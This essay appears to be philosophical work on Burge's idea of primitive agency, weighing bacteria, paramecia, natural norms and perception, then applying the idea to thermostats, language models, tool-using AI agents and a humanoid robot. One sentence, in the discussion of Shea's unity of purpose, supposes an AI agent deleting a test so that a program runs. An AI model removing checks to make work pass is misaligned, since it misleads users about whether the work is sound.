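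Moving this way requires a different sort of coordination. A cell that put out pseudopods equally on all sides would stay where it was, so a growing pseudopod has to suppress the others. White blood cells crawl in much the same way, and their membrane seems to help. When one front pushes forward, it stretches the membrane, and the tension makes it harder for another front to form elsewhere. Competition between the parts is enough to give the cell one direction at a time, without any part directing the process.

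White blood cells also raise a difficulty, because some of them chase bacteria through the body and engulf them, as an amoeba does. If coordinating its own movement makes a cell an agent, each of us contains billions of agents. Burge would presumably say that a white blood cell is a subsystem of a person, so its chase is neither the person's action nor the behavior of an individual. He may be right, but then whether a cell acts depends partly on whether it belongs to a larger organism. That condition can't distinguish bacteria from paramecia, since both usually live on their own.

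### Agents that do not think

Biologists have debated whether bacteria have a kind of cognition, and they regularly write about "decision-making" in cells. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, draws on this research to argue that bacteria are adaptive agents but not cognitive ones.

Fulda cites a 2008 study of *E. coli* by Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie, which shows why someone might want a position in between. When the bacterium enters a mammal's gut, it first gets warmer and later runs short of oxygen. Warmth alone causes *E. coli* to turn down genes that it needs for using oxygen, as though it expected the shortage. The researchers then grew bacteria for many generations in conditions where warmth came before plentiful oxygen, and the link largely disappeared. But selection had changed the lineage, and a single bacterium could not work out a new connection when the old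 one no longer held. This is roughly what Fulda means when he says that bacteria lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive agents have.

Fulda thinks that agency, the capacity to respond to affordances, comes in degrees, from single cells up to cognitive agents. He calls it a "gross" behavioral capacity, meaning that it belongs to the organism's overall behavior. The word serves much the same purpose as Burge's "whole organism". Without it, an intestine that absorbs sugar whenever sugar is available would also be responding to an affordance. So Fulda still has to distinguish what an organism does from what its parts do. But he shows that one can deny that bacteria think without denying that they act. Someone who excludes bacteria from agency needs a reason other than their lack of a mind, particularly if he includes paramecia, which Burge doesn't think represent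 anything either.

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde offered a more explicit list of three requirements for an agent. It must define its own individuality by distinguishing itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment, which they call interactional asymmetry. And it must regulate this activity in relation to norms, by which it can do better or worse.

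*E. coli* meets the first condition because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. A drop of oil also has a boundary but does not maintain it. The bacterium meets the second condition when it swims, but not when a current carries it. A paramecium meets both conditions for the same reasons.

The condition about norms is harder to apply. On their account, the norms come from the system's need to keep itself going. Yet in 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* gathers around some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to live on the sugar galactose still swim toward it. The receptors respond to the chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. If regulation in relation to norms requires the cell to detect the actual benefit, this kind of chemotaxis doesn't qualify. But the paramecia in Jennings's drop gained nothing from the acid either. Gathering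 in weak acid is usually worthwhile for them because it often surrounds the decaying matter and bacteria they feed on. Both cells, like people, follow signs of food that can be wrong.

### Where a line might fall

The three kinds of cell differ in several respects that someone might use to separate them.

| | *E. coli* | Paramecium | Amoeba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell nucleus | No | Yes | Yes |
| What links the moving parts | A diffusing protein | Membrane voltage and calcium | Chemical signals and, probably, membrane tension |
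| Does the stimulus set the new direction? | No | No, in the avoiding reaction | Yes, in a gradient |
| How it takes in food | Through its membranes | Through a mouth | By surrounding it |

Bacteria lack a nucleus, which is their most familiar difference from paramecia and amoebae but the least relevant one here. The nucleus doesn't steer a paramecium from moment to moment, so its absence from *E. coli* can't show that nothing coordinates the bacterium's swimming.

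A criterion based on steering would include the amoeba but exclude both the bacterium and the avoiding reaction. It would still include some other bacteria. *Synechocystis*, a photosynthetic bacterium, crawls toward light. Its round body acts as a tiny lens that focuses the light on the side farthest from the source, and the cell moves away from the bright spot. This is a taxis in the strict sense, although the cell has no nucleus.

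The best case for excluding bacteria from primitive agency is based on how they feed. *E. coli* has no mouth to turn toward its food, and everything it consumes comes in through its membranes, as in the protein transfer that Burge does not count as active. So it does nothing quite like eating as Burge describes it, which is one of his leading examples of action. This argument should not be attributed to Burge, but it follows fairly naturally from what he says about the paramecium.

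Even so, it would show only that *E. coli* doesn't act when it feeds. Burge lists swimming separately, and he does not say that an organism must also eat in order to act by swimming. Some eukaryotes also lack mouths. The astomes, relatives of the paramecium that live in the guts of worms, absorb food through their surface and swim with cilia. It would be strange to say that a paramecium acts when it swims and an astome does not, since both use cilia.

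One could reasonably hold that action requires more coordination than *E. coli* has. A paramecium reverses thousands of cilia together, but in 93 of the 210 *E. coli* tumbles that Mears and colleagues examined, only one flagellum turned clockwise, so a small part of the cell seems to have interrupted the run by itself. If Burge's phrase "not purely from subsystems" applied to each tumble separately, about half of them might qualify as action and the rest not, although they would look much the same to an observer.

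But single tumbles are probably the wrong thing to assess. A person walking across a room sometimes shifts her weight because of a reflex in one ankle, yet the walk is still something she does. The bacterium's progress toward food depends on how the length of its runs varies over time, which in turn depends on the receptors, the chemical record of the recent past and the signal that all the motors share. One motor can end a run, but it can't produce this progress by itself. Requiring more coordination would also mean specifying how much is enough, which Burge's formula doesn't do.

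Pollon's own test, whether an organism's movement trades off competing needs, gives the same result. He finds such a trade-off in the alga *Chlamydomonas*. In 1974 Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractive chemical and a harmful one at the same time. The bacteria moved toward the mixture or away from it depending on which chemical had the stronger effect, because both influence the same signal to the motors. This trade-off is very simple, but the one in *Chlamydomonas* is too.

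None of these differences justifies counting a paramecium's swimming as action but not a bacterium's. Burge should either accept that some bacteria, such as *E. coli*, act too, which his way of revising concepts easily allows, or remove the paramecium from his examples. Removing it would weaken his position more, because his case for agency without representation relies so heavily on single cells.

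## Natural norms and what counts as success for an organism

When a single cell acts, its action can go well or badly. A paramecium that backs away from an obstacle may get past it on the next attempt or run into it again. McAdam's answer to the problem of the disappearing agent depended on such standards of success, which Burge calls natural norms, but did not say where they come from.

### Standards that nobody has to accept

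A norm is a standard by which something can go right or wrong. Some norms, such as the British rule of driving on the left, exist only because people accept them, but a natural norm applies whatever anyone thinks of it. Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function* quotes Burge's definition from page 311 of *Origins of Objectivity*: good and bad functioning do not depend on any individual's "having a positive or negative attitude toward the function or the norm". No individual has to set the norm or agree to it either.

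A natural norm can apply to an organism that knows nothing about it. An animal's heart can work badly even if the animal has no idea that it has a heart. A natural norm is also not an average. If a disease infected every elm in a country, the typical elm there would fall short of the norm for elms.

As the elms show, natural norms apply far more widely than action does. Burge doesn't credit plants with behavior, yet a plant can do well or badly. Natural norms also apply to passive behavior, since a cough can clear the airway or fail to. So being able to succeed or fail is no evidence that something acts, and natural norms can't provide the missing definition of "central". But when an organism does act, they determine what counts as success.

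### When the parts work and the action fails

Burge distinguishes the functions of parts from "whole-animal functions", such as eating, navigating and mating. For example, the function of the calcium channels in a paramecium's cilia is to let in calcium when the membrane's voltage changes, whereas the function of eating is to nourish the cell.

An organism can go hungry even when all its parts work properly, and it can find food even when one of them is defective. Suppose that the drop of weak acid in which Jennings's paramecia gathered contains no bacteria, but the water just beyond it is full of them. A normal paramecium that has swum into the drop turns back whenever it reaches the edge. Its channels open and its cilia reverse together as they should, but the cell goes hungry. A pawn mutant, whose channels don't work, can't back up, so it swims out of the drop and into the food.

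We can judge an action by whether it usually works or by whether it worked this time. A doctor can prescribe the right drug and the patient may still die. Similarly, the normal cell turned back at the edge of an acid patch, which is usually a good thing for a paramecium to do, but it didn't get food. One might call this bad luck, but the cell still failed by the second standard.

Biological functions serve both survival and reproduction, which can conflict. A male *Antechinus* that dies from mating may leave more offspring than one that mates less and survives longer. By Burge's standard, his mating succeeds even though it kills him. "Success for the individual" must therefore mean success in one of the individual's activities, which need not make the individual better off.

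### Whether norms bind only those who can recognize them

Many philosophers would say all this stretches the word "norm". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity*, drawing on Christine Korsgaard, says that norms move us by giving us reasons, not by causing us to do things. A paramecium has no idea of a reason. James Barham discusses the same worry in an article that Moss and Nicholson (2012) introduce in *On nature and normativity*. He writes that many people feel reasons exist only where someone can consciously weigh them, so that human beings act and other animals merely behave. It is also puzzling how a prescription could exist with nobody to prescribe it.

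The best argument for this view starts from the difference between conforming to a norm and following it. If a pigeon walking across a chessboard happens to push a pawn forward one square, the pawn ends up where a legal move would have put it, but the pigeon hasn't made a move. A player makes a move partly because the rules allow it. Voltage and calcium cause a paramecium's behavior, and the cell reacts the same way whether or not the reaction helps it. So when a biologist says that the cell ought to back away, the standard seems to be the biologist's. Someone else could grade the cell by how pretty its path looks under a microscope, and that standard would have as much to do with the cell as the biologist's does.

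Barham replies that we also say plants must have water and dogs ought to get exercise, so not all requirements are prescriptions. This is weak evidence, because we say cars must have oil too. He makes a better argument with his cat, who jumps down from the windowsill and goes to the kitchen, where her milk is, much as he sometimes goes there for a glass of water while thinking about something else. If his trip counts as acting for a reason, it is hard to see why hers doesn't. Only he could have stopped to deliberate, but he didn't, so that ability does little to explain why his trip was an action.

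In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley answers the related objection that a reason can't be an animal's own unless the animal has a concept of it. She argues that an animal's perceptions and intentions together can make an action reasonable from the animal's own point of view. Such an animal can try another means to an end when one fails. Her argument is persuasive for cats but doesn't apply to the paramecium, which has no intentions on Burge's view and responds to a second collision much as it did to the first.

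Burge doesn't need to extend reasons that far, because his definition doesn't require natural norms to guide anyone. He can agree that the paramecium, like the pigeon, isn't following a rule. A diseased elm isn't following one either, and it is still doing badly. He does have to answer the charge that the biologist has merely picked a standard, and he can appeal to natural selection. Paramecia have the avoiding reaction because it helped earlier paramecia survive. A biologist could be wrong about that, whereas a preference for pretty paths involves no such fact to be wrong about.

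Korsgaard's side is therefore right about reasons, and probably about blame, but this doesn't count against natural norms. It does limit Burge's norms, which let him say that a cell did badly, but not that it ought to have done better in the sense in which a person ought to keep a promise. Barham goes further than Burge and holds that every living thing, and nothing else, is literally a normative agent. His paradigm of an organism is a single bacterium.

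### How perception keeps things constant

An organism that perceives can also go wrong by perceiving inaccurately. Burge explains this through perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same despite large changes in sensory stimulation.

Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, uses the example of a newspaper. The amount of light a surface sends to the eye, *L*, depends on the fraction of light it reflects, *R*, and on the strength of the light that falls on it, *I*:

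*L* = *R* × *I*.

Suppose white paper reflects 80 percent of the light and black ink reflects 5 percent. If indoor light has a strength of 100 units, the paper sends 80 units to the eye and the ink sends 5. In sunlight a hundred times as strong, the paper sends 8,000 and the ink sends 500. The ink in sunlight sends about six times as much light as the paper did indoors, yet it still looks black.

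The visual system can't work out *R* from *L* alone, because a dark surface in strong light and a pale surface in weak light can send the same amount of light to the eye. But the paper sends sixteen times as much light as the ink in both places. If the system compares neighboring surfaces as though the same light fell on both, the strength of the light cancels out, leaving only the difference between the surfaces. If the light differs, for instance because a hidden lamp lights only one surface, the comparison gives the wrong answer and the person sees an illusion. The same process explains both the accurate perception and the mistaken one, which is why Burge thinks psychologists need the idea of accuracy.

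Psychologists call such regularities "assumptions", though nobody has to assume them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge says that the visual system doesn't represent these regularities, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.

Burge doesn't count every kind of constancy as perceptual. A salmon returning to its breeding grounds moves its head from side to side, samples the water for chemical traces and heads toward the side where they are stronger. It stays on course through many changes in its surroundings. But Gross explains that, for Burge, the sampling and its connection to the muscles account for all of this, so saying that the fish represents the direction of its home would explain nothing further.

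### What eating and navigating contribute

Burge uses facts about how an animal lives to help determine what its perceptions are about, because perceptual constancy alone doesn't determine this. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state might be about a fly, a small black moving thing or the front half of a fly. Burge rules out strange candidates like the front half because frogs catch and eat whole flies. He admits that he needs other evidence to decide between a fly and a small black moving thing.

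In *Mindless accuracy*, Morgan (2018) doubts that the method can exclude even the strange candidates. A rabbit needs to avoid snakes, but it also needs to avoid bringers of death, and the snake is both. Vicente goes further and says that an animal's way of life only gives scientists hints about which computations its senses perform. On this view, the computations determine what the animal perceives, and Burge never describes one whose result is "prey" or "danger". The newspaper example supports Vicente, since comparing the light from neighboring surfaces tells an animal how dark they are, not whether they are edible. Burge can still make the weaker claim that eating and navigating help explain why an animal has those computations and not others.

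It is also unclear how much agency this explanation needs. Burge holds that perceptions must have some use to be about anything definite. Gross points out that the use may be passive, as in blushing or freezing in fright. Burge imagines an animal that sees only lightness or color, with no sense of where anything is, and that perhaps closes its shell in response. If a peripheral system closes the shell, this animal perceives and has a use for its perceptions, but it needn't act on them. Agency may have come before perception on Earth, and most perceiving animals certainly act, but Burge's requirement of use doesn't show that perception is impossible without action.

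### An alarm that goes off too often

Accuracy is a natural norm, since a perception is accurate or not regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Burge denies that it is a biological norm. He sees a "root mismatch" between inaccuracy and the failure of a biological function, because "accuracy is not in itself a practical value". As Gross observes, this commits him to natural norms that biology can't account for.

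His example is a predator detector that goes off too often. Such a detector might be useful in two ways, which support his conclusion to different degrees.

The usual explanation is that some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose that it is a thousand times worse for a bird to be caught than to fly off for nothing. If the chance that a predator is present is *p*, flying off is worthwhile when

1000*p* > 1 − *p*,

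that is, when *p* is greater than 1 in 1,001. A bird could be wrong hundreds of times for every time it was right and still be doing the best it could with the evidence it had. Morgan mentions the hair-trigger startle response of many birds as a case of this kind. But each false alarm still costs the bird something. A detector that made no mistakes would serve it better, if it were no more expensive to grow and run.

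In Burge's version the animal benefits from the exercise, so a perfectly accurate detector might leave it worse off. This makes the example better for his purpose. Burge concludes that the detector matters biologically only for its contribution to the animal's response, and ultimately to the animal's fitness, so detecting predators is not a biological function in its own right.

### Vicente's objection

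According to Vicente, Burge argues that a trait has the biological function of doing something only if selection favored the trait for that effect. Burge's second premise is that selection favored the state in the animal's head for making the animal run, not for representing accurately. He concludes that representing accurately is not a biological function of the state.

Vicente agrees that accuracy and usefulness do not always go together, but denies that this makes accuracy non-biological. He relies on Fred Dretske's account of how a state comes to represent something. At first, some structure in the animal tends to become active when something nearby changes suddenly. It then becomes linked to running away, which helps the animal survive, and selection preserves the link. On Dretske's account, the structure now has two functions, to indicate sudden changes and to make the animal run. Similarly,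 a strip of metal that bends with the temperature acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat to control the heating. In a useful false alarm, the structure performs its function of making the animal run but not its function of indicating a sudden change. Both functions come from selection, so both are biological.

One might object that the structure could have been activating in error from the start. Vicente answers that before selection its activation was neither correct nor incorrect, and there was only a fairly reliable connection. He adds that people who find this unconvincing can turn to Millikan's account, on which the state has the function of matching whatever the animal's response needs in order to serve its purpose. The state could then have been incorrect from the start.

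Vicente requires the connection with sudden changes to help explain why selection favored running; it isn't enough that selection produced the connection. Selection favored hearts, and hearts thump, but thumping is not what hearts are for. Dretske's account passes this test, because an animal that ran at random moments would have wasted its energy, and predators would have caught it anyway. Vicente concedes that accurate representation, unlike the match between a chameleon's skin and its background, is not an effect that selection favors. He may concede too much, since running helped because it tended to happen at the right times.

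Burge could reply that a false alarm needn't involve any malfunction. The jumpy bird's detector is set just as selection would set it, yet the bird is usually wrong when it takes off. But a thing can fail to perform its function without being defective. Nearly all sperm cells fail to fertilize an egg, though many have nothing wrong with them.

The hardest case for Vicente extends one of Burge's own. All the predators die out, but the animals keep running from imaginary ones because the exercise is good for them. The alarm's connection with predators no longer explains why running is worthwhile, so on Dretske's account the alarm should eventually lose the function of indicating them. Burge might say that the animals' visual systems still perform the same computations and still represent predators, now always wrongly. The two accounts therefore differ, but the difference doesn't clearly favor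 Burge, because he uses the animals' needs to help fix what they perceive, and these animals no longer need to avoid anything.

Vicente has shown that Burge's argument doesn't establish that accuracy is not a biological norm. Vicente claims only that accuracy may be one, which is enough for his objection. The outcome hardly matters for primitive agency, because a paramecium's swimming is subject to biological norms on either view.

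### Plants that tell the time

Even if accuracy is a separate norm, it might not be a mark of the mind. Morgan argues that Burge's theory fails to pick out anything distinctively psychological.

Morgan begins with the white balance in digital cameras, which recovers the colors of surfaces under different lighting, often by assuming that a scene is gray on average. Some of the best methods come directly from the science Burge relies on. Nobody thinks that a camera has a mind, so Morgan concludes that constancy isn't sufficient for one. Burge can reply, because he denies that constancy is an independent test. On his view, a constancy counts as perceptual only if it operates on representations, and he can say that a camera's doesn't. But then we can't use constancy to tell which systems perceive unless we already know which of them represent. The word "central" had the same weakness in disputed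 cases of action.

Burge seems to rely more on the claim that only psychologists need the notion of accuracy in their explanations. He wrote in 2014 that "no science takes [a] plant's internal states to have accuracy or truth conditions". Morgan replies that plant biologists do this when they study circadian clocks, the roughly daily chemical cycles found in most organisms. *Lavatera*, a flowering plant, turns its leaves during the night toward where the sun will rise. *Arabidopsis*, a small weed common in laboratories, prepares its chemical defenses for the hours when insects usually feed. Biologists explain both behaviors partly by saying that the plant's clock is accurate, and they test the explanation by altering the plant's genes or raising it under artificial days and nights.

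Burge could say that "accurate" here just means "useful to the plant". Morgan answers with an imaginary insect that has evolved to attack a little later than the others, when the plant has used up its defenses. With this insect around, a clock that keeps better time leaves the plant worse off. Accuracy therefore differs from usefulness here, as it does in Burge's own example.

Accuracy is not a standard that applies to every biological clock. One species of Somalian cavefish has lived in darkness for about two million years, and its internal cycle has drifted to roughly 47 hours. The cycle still regulates the fish's metabolism but no longer keeps the fish synchronized with day and night. If a mutant's clock matched the solar day, the match would be a coincidence and would not explain anything.

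Burge's best reply is probably that biologists could call the clock "in step with the day" instead of "accurate" and lose nothing. Morgan would ask why psychologists couldn't make a similar substitution. They might answer that vision has to work out what is out there from stimulation that fits many different arrangements, while a clock only has to stay in step. Morgan points out, however, that a plant's clock also combines several ambiguous cues, such as light and heat. There may be a difference of degree, but it doesn't look like the sharp boundary between mind and the rest of nature that Burge wants.

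Morgan himself tentatively suggests that a state belongs to a mind when it combines with information from other senses in a single map of the space around the individual, which then guides the whole organism's intentional actions. This would make whole-organism action part of the explanation of mind, so what makes an action the whole organism's would matter even more than it does to Burge.

If Morgan is right, plants and perhaps single cells can represent things without having minds. Burge could then still say that a paramecium acts without a mind, but he could no longer be confident that it acts without representing anything.

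### Norms without a history

Burge bases biological norms on natural selection, and so on the past. Suppose a cell exactly like a paramecium came together by chance this morning. It would have no ancestors, so on his account none of its parts would have a function, and its swimming could go neither well nor badly. This seems wrong to many people. Fulda compares two accounts that avoid this result by basing norms only on what an organism is like now.

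The organizational account, developed by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, starts from the fact that organisms keep themselves in existence. A cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane. The cell exists only as long as its parts keep producing one another. On this account, whatever helps keep the cell in existence is doing what it should, including the flagellum that takes a bacterium to its food. Wayne Christensen likewise bases norms on the organization that keeps a living system going, and rejects the account based on selection.

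Fulda objects that this makes failure all or nothing. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it doesn't cease to exist. A defender could say that each missed insect brings the animal a little closer to starving, so failure comes in degrees. This reply works well enough for eating, but not for mating, which does nothing to maintain the male *Antechinus*. One could say that the lineage maintains itself, but then the norm would belong to the lineage, not the animal.

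The dynamical account, which Fulda associates with Denis Walsh, starts from what organisms do. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. The cheetah has a goal because it tends to reach the same result in different circumstances by changing what it does. The goal and the circumstances together determine what the cheetah should do next. If the gazelle goes left and the cheetah goes right, the cheetah has made a mistake, whether or not it later eats.

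The three accounts give different answers about the same cases.

| | Selection (Burge) | Self-maintenance | Goal-directed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an animal failed if it misses an insect? | Yes | Only to a degree | Yes |
| Does *Antechinus* succeed in mating itself to death? | Yes, if it leaves more offspring | No | Yes, if mating is its goal |
| Do norms apply to a cell with no ancestors? | No | Yes | Yes, if it adjusts to circumstances |

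The dynamical account handles these cases best, but Fulda admits that it doesn't explain what in an organism makes such behavior possible. DiFrisco and Gawne also object that dying would count as a goal on this account. Fulda can answer that a goal is something an organism reaches by drawing on a repertoire of responses to its affordances. However, he defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, so this answer helps only someone who can already recognize one of them.

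He proposes to combine the accounts, and compares agency to viscosity. Physicists can describe how honey and water flow without mentioning the molecules that make them viscous. Likewise, the dynamical account would describe what agency is, and the organizational account would explain what produces it in living things. This suits Burge's habit of identifying actions before anyone knows the physiology. But Fulda finds goal-directedness in many places, including white blood cells, DNA repair and even protein folding. Burge needs norms of action to separate an organism's success from the success of its parts, and neither account does this, alone or combined with the other.

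The dynamical account is also harder for simple organisms to satisfy than Burge's. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned the other way if the gazelle had. The direction of a paramecium's turn doesn't depend on where the obstacle is, so a single avoiding reaction doesn't adjust to circumstances in this way. A series of reactions comes closer, because the cell repeats the reaction until it gets past the obstacle. On the dynamical account, the series may therefore have a goal even though no single turn does. Burge can say that even one turn goes well or badly, because of what such turns did for the cell's ancestors.

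## Where AI systems fall

Burge's formula requires behavior by "the whole organism", and he traces biological functions to natural selection. A robot is not an organism and, like a cell that came together by chance, has no ancestors. Taken literally, the account excludes every machine, however it works.

Burge developed the account for animals and single cells. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he leaves the explanation of action that came before representation to biology and the study of animal behavior. Any conclusion about AI therefore extends his account and should not be attributed to him.

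The extension is possible because "organism" does two jobs in the formula. It implies that the agent is alive, and it contrasts the whole agent with its parts. Most of the difficulties with the account concern wholes and parts, and machines have parts too. With "individual" in place of "organism", the account leads to four questions about any system:

- What is the individual?
- Which processes belong to it, and which only to its parts?
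- Does its behavior issue from something that coordinates those parts?
- Is there a standard of success that applies to the whole?

### How AI researchers define agency

Definitions of agency for AI usually consider whether the system plans, learns or represents anything, but none of these questions does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines a "functional agency" that a self-driving car has, because the car steers and brakes according to its situation, models how steering and braking change its position and speed, and adapts to road conditions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats one such ability, modeling the results of the different things one might do, as the essence of agency. A paramecium probably can't do that. Burge doesn't require a model, but he does require that the behavior come from the whole system, which these definitions don't.

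The vocabulary also differs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "action" for a single step and "behavior" for steps that a system selects, orders and revises in pursuit of an aim. Burge's usage is nearly the reverse, with action as the more demanding notion. An engineer who says that a program took an action may mean only that it clicked a button.

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives a more detailed scheme, with five dimensions of agency. A system is goal-directed if it reaches certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. It is autonomous if it can function without someone intentionally setting it going, and more so if it relies on learning. It has efficacy if it affects the world without anyone's help. The other two dimensions are planning and acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality.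 Every living thing has at least a little of the first three. A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, but otherwise a system can score high on one dimension and low on another.

Shivering scores surprisingly well on Dung's dimensions. It maintains a temperature against disturbances, starts without anyone's intervention and warms the body. The dimensions compare what whole systems can do, and they weren't meant to separate a mammal's shivering from its walking. So a machine's good score doesn't show that it acts in Burge's sense, because the score might come from a process that, like shivering, isn't action in that sense.

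### A thermostat

According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), some approaches in AI count even a thermostat as an agent. The paper cites a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that sorts agents into five kinds of increasing sophistication. Systems near the bottom follow rules of the form "if this, do that", and the next kind up also has a simple internal model.

When a room gets too cold, the thermostat closes a switch and the boiler starts. If we count only the device on the wall as the individual, it contains a single pathway from a sensor to a switch, so a center would have nothing to coordinate. In this respect it is like an isolated reflex arc. Burge allows the simplest action to be a mere reaction, so the rigidity of the thermostat's response does not by itself rule out agency.

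Even if the whole heating system of a building is treated as the individual, its heating is at best the counterpart of passive behavior. In a large office building, a controller runs boilers, pumps and valves together to keep hundreds of rooms at the right temperature. The hypothalamus also coordinates subsystems when a mammal shivers, and Burge counts shivering as passive. A cold mammal can also get up and walk somewhere warmer, but the building has no counterpart to that behavior.

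A thermostat has too little to coordinate to count as a primitive agent, but its lack of representation doesn't rule it out. As a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, philosophers have found ways to credit thermostats with representational states, but Burge considers these attributions trivial because they don't help explain what happens. He thinks the same about attributing such states to the paramecium, which he still regards as an agent.

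### A language model producing one reply

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for using them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ to a prompt is therefore

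*P* = *p*(*w*₁ | prompt) × *p*(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | prompt, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on everything that came before it, so the text itself carries information from one step to the next.

It is hard to say what the individual is in an AI system. The file of weights does nothing by itself. A running copy of the model may process requests from many people at once. A conversation has a clear beginning and end, but it is a text, which cannot act. The least bad candidate is the few seconds of computation that produce a reply.

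A bacterium's membrane separates it from the surrounding water, whether or not anyone has decided where the cell ends. It is harder to say what counts as the whole system for a language model, because engineers decide which computations to run together and could divide them differently without changing the reply.

The evidence of coordination is better. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rhyming couplets. They found that, before the model began the second line, it had internal activity corresponding to words the line might end with, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in another suitable word. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Disturbing one process changed the words of an entire line together. Buehler's method calls for this kind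 of experiment, but this one concerns only one sort of task and doesn't show that a single process coordinates everything the model writes.

Dung finds little agency in a language model without tools, because it lacks autonomy (it does nothing until someone sends a prompt) and efficacy (it only produces text). Both points would matter less to Burge. A reaction also waits for a stimulus, but it can still be an action. Similarly, a general who only gives orders is still doing something. Dung is right that other people have to carry out the orders, but that only limits what the general can achieve by giving them.

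A paramecium is usually already swimming when it hits an obstacle, and the collision changes what it was doing. A language model, by contrast, does nothing between replies, so a prompt starts activity rather than redirecting activity already under way. A single reply may involve a kind of central coordination, but it is hard to call the reply an individual's behavior if no individual exists before and after it.

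### An AI agent with tools and memory

An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists the usual components as language models, tools, skills, memory, planners, sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) and the software that connects them. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in a program. The model outputs a request to open a file, the connecting software opens it and adds the contents to the transcript, and the model outputs the next request. This continues until the model outputs a message that the job is done or something else stops the loop.

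In its guidance for developers, Anthropic distinguishes agents of this kind from "workflows", in which programmers fix the order of the steps and the model only fills them in. The distinction is useful to engineers, but Burge's account gives no reason to deny agency to a workflow, because a fixed program can coordinate subsystems too. Burge doesn't require flexibility, though flexible behavior, as in the dog that finds a new path, is better evidence of coordination.

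An AI agent, as an individual, is presumably the model, the connecting software and the memory together. A search engine the agent uses is not part of it, just as a stick is not part of the chimpanzee that fishes for termites with it. But the boundary is partly a matter of convention. A company can replace the model halfway through a task and keep the transcript and notes. An organism also replaces its materials, but gradually and by its own activity. If the AI agent is still the same individual after the replacement, what continues is mostly the transcript and notes.

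Once we have fixed the boundary, we can sort the processes roughly as Burge sorts the paramecium's. When the agent looks through a folder, finds the faulty file and corrects it, the whole system takes part. When the connecting software resends a request that the network dropped, a subsystem acts alone, and the model may never receive any sign of this. Resending is necessary for the job, just as the gullet must expand for the paramecium to eat, but it isn't something the agent does.

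Memory lets the system coordinate steps that are far apart in a task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks exceed the limit. Anthropic described in 2025 how an agent playing Pokémon kept notes on its progress. After the software cleared the transcript, the agent read the notes and continued plans that took hours. These notes resemble the methyl tags on a bacterium's receptors, since both link present behavior to what happened earlier. One could test the notes' role by deleting them partway through a task. If the notes coordinate the behavior, each step should still make sense by itself, but the steps should no longer work together toward a goal.

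An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, warns that engineers can't expect robust goal-directed behavior just from combining modules for perception, planning and action. It compares that expectation to the failed hope of building a complete vision system from separate tricks for detecting edges and shapes. The essay recommends learning from how natural agents balance competing objectives over long periods.

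The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that if we attribute goals to a system by looking for real internal states that represent them, we should also require an agent to have unity of purpose. Without this requirement, a system could count as an agent even if it had many such states working against one another and didn't balance its goals. Dennett's approach instead attributes whatever goals best fit a system's behavior. Those goals will be fairly coherent, because incoherent ones wouldn't fit any pattern.

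In *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of the paper, Shea describes someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing these goals, because if he switched between restraint and gorging, he would undermine whatever he had just achieved. Shea thinks this danger grows as a system becomes better at pursuing goals, and he notes that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people. An AI agent has the same problem if it deletes a test to make a program run and then, a few steps later, restores the test because the user asked for thorough testing.

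Shea's unity of purpose differs from Burge's central coordination. A paramecium that only reacts has hardly any competing goals, so it can be coordinated without reconciling them. A person torn between two careers may apply for one job on Monday and turn it down on Tuesday, and both are plainly her actions. But unity of purpose is good evidence that something coordinates a complex system, because many separate mechanisms are unlikely to balance the same goals in the same way by accident. Shea treats unity of purpose as a matter of degree, which suits AI agents because they often keep to one purpose for a long task but sometimes lose it.

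### A robot with a slow planner and a fast controller

In February 2025 the American company Figure described Helix, a system that controls the upper body of its humanoid robots. A large model takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as to pick up a particular object. Its output, a list of numbers updated 7 to 9 times a second, goes to a much smaller model. The smaller model also receives the camera images, and it sends commands to the arms, hands, torso and head 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from the large model.

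The individual is much easier to identify in a robot, because its body has a clear boundary and the parts inside move together. The company Figure showed two robots putting away groceries together, each running a copy of the same weights. It would be strange to count them as one individual for that reason, since one robot can drop a bag without the other dropping anything.

Helix's slow model selects the object and its fast model shapes the fingers around it, which also seems to fit Burge's phrase about coordinating central capacities with "their peripheral realizations". But being slower doesn't make a part central. Buehler found that people's slow attention system is not the center of attention, because it also operates when nobody is guiding it. The robot's fast model might do much of the coordinating, since it keeps the arms, torso and hands working together. Engineers could test this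 by freezing the slow model's output mid-task. If that model only supplies the goal, the robot should keep moving smoothly toward the original object, even after a person gives a new instruction.

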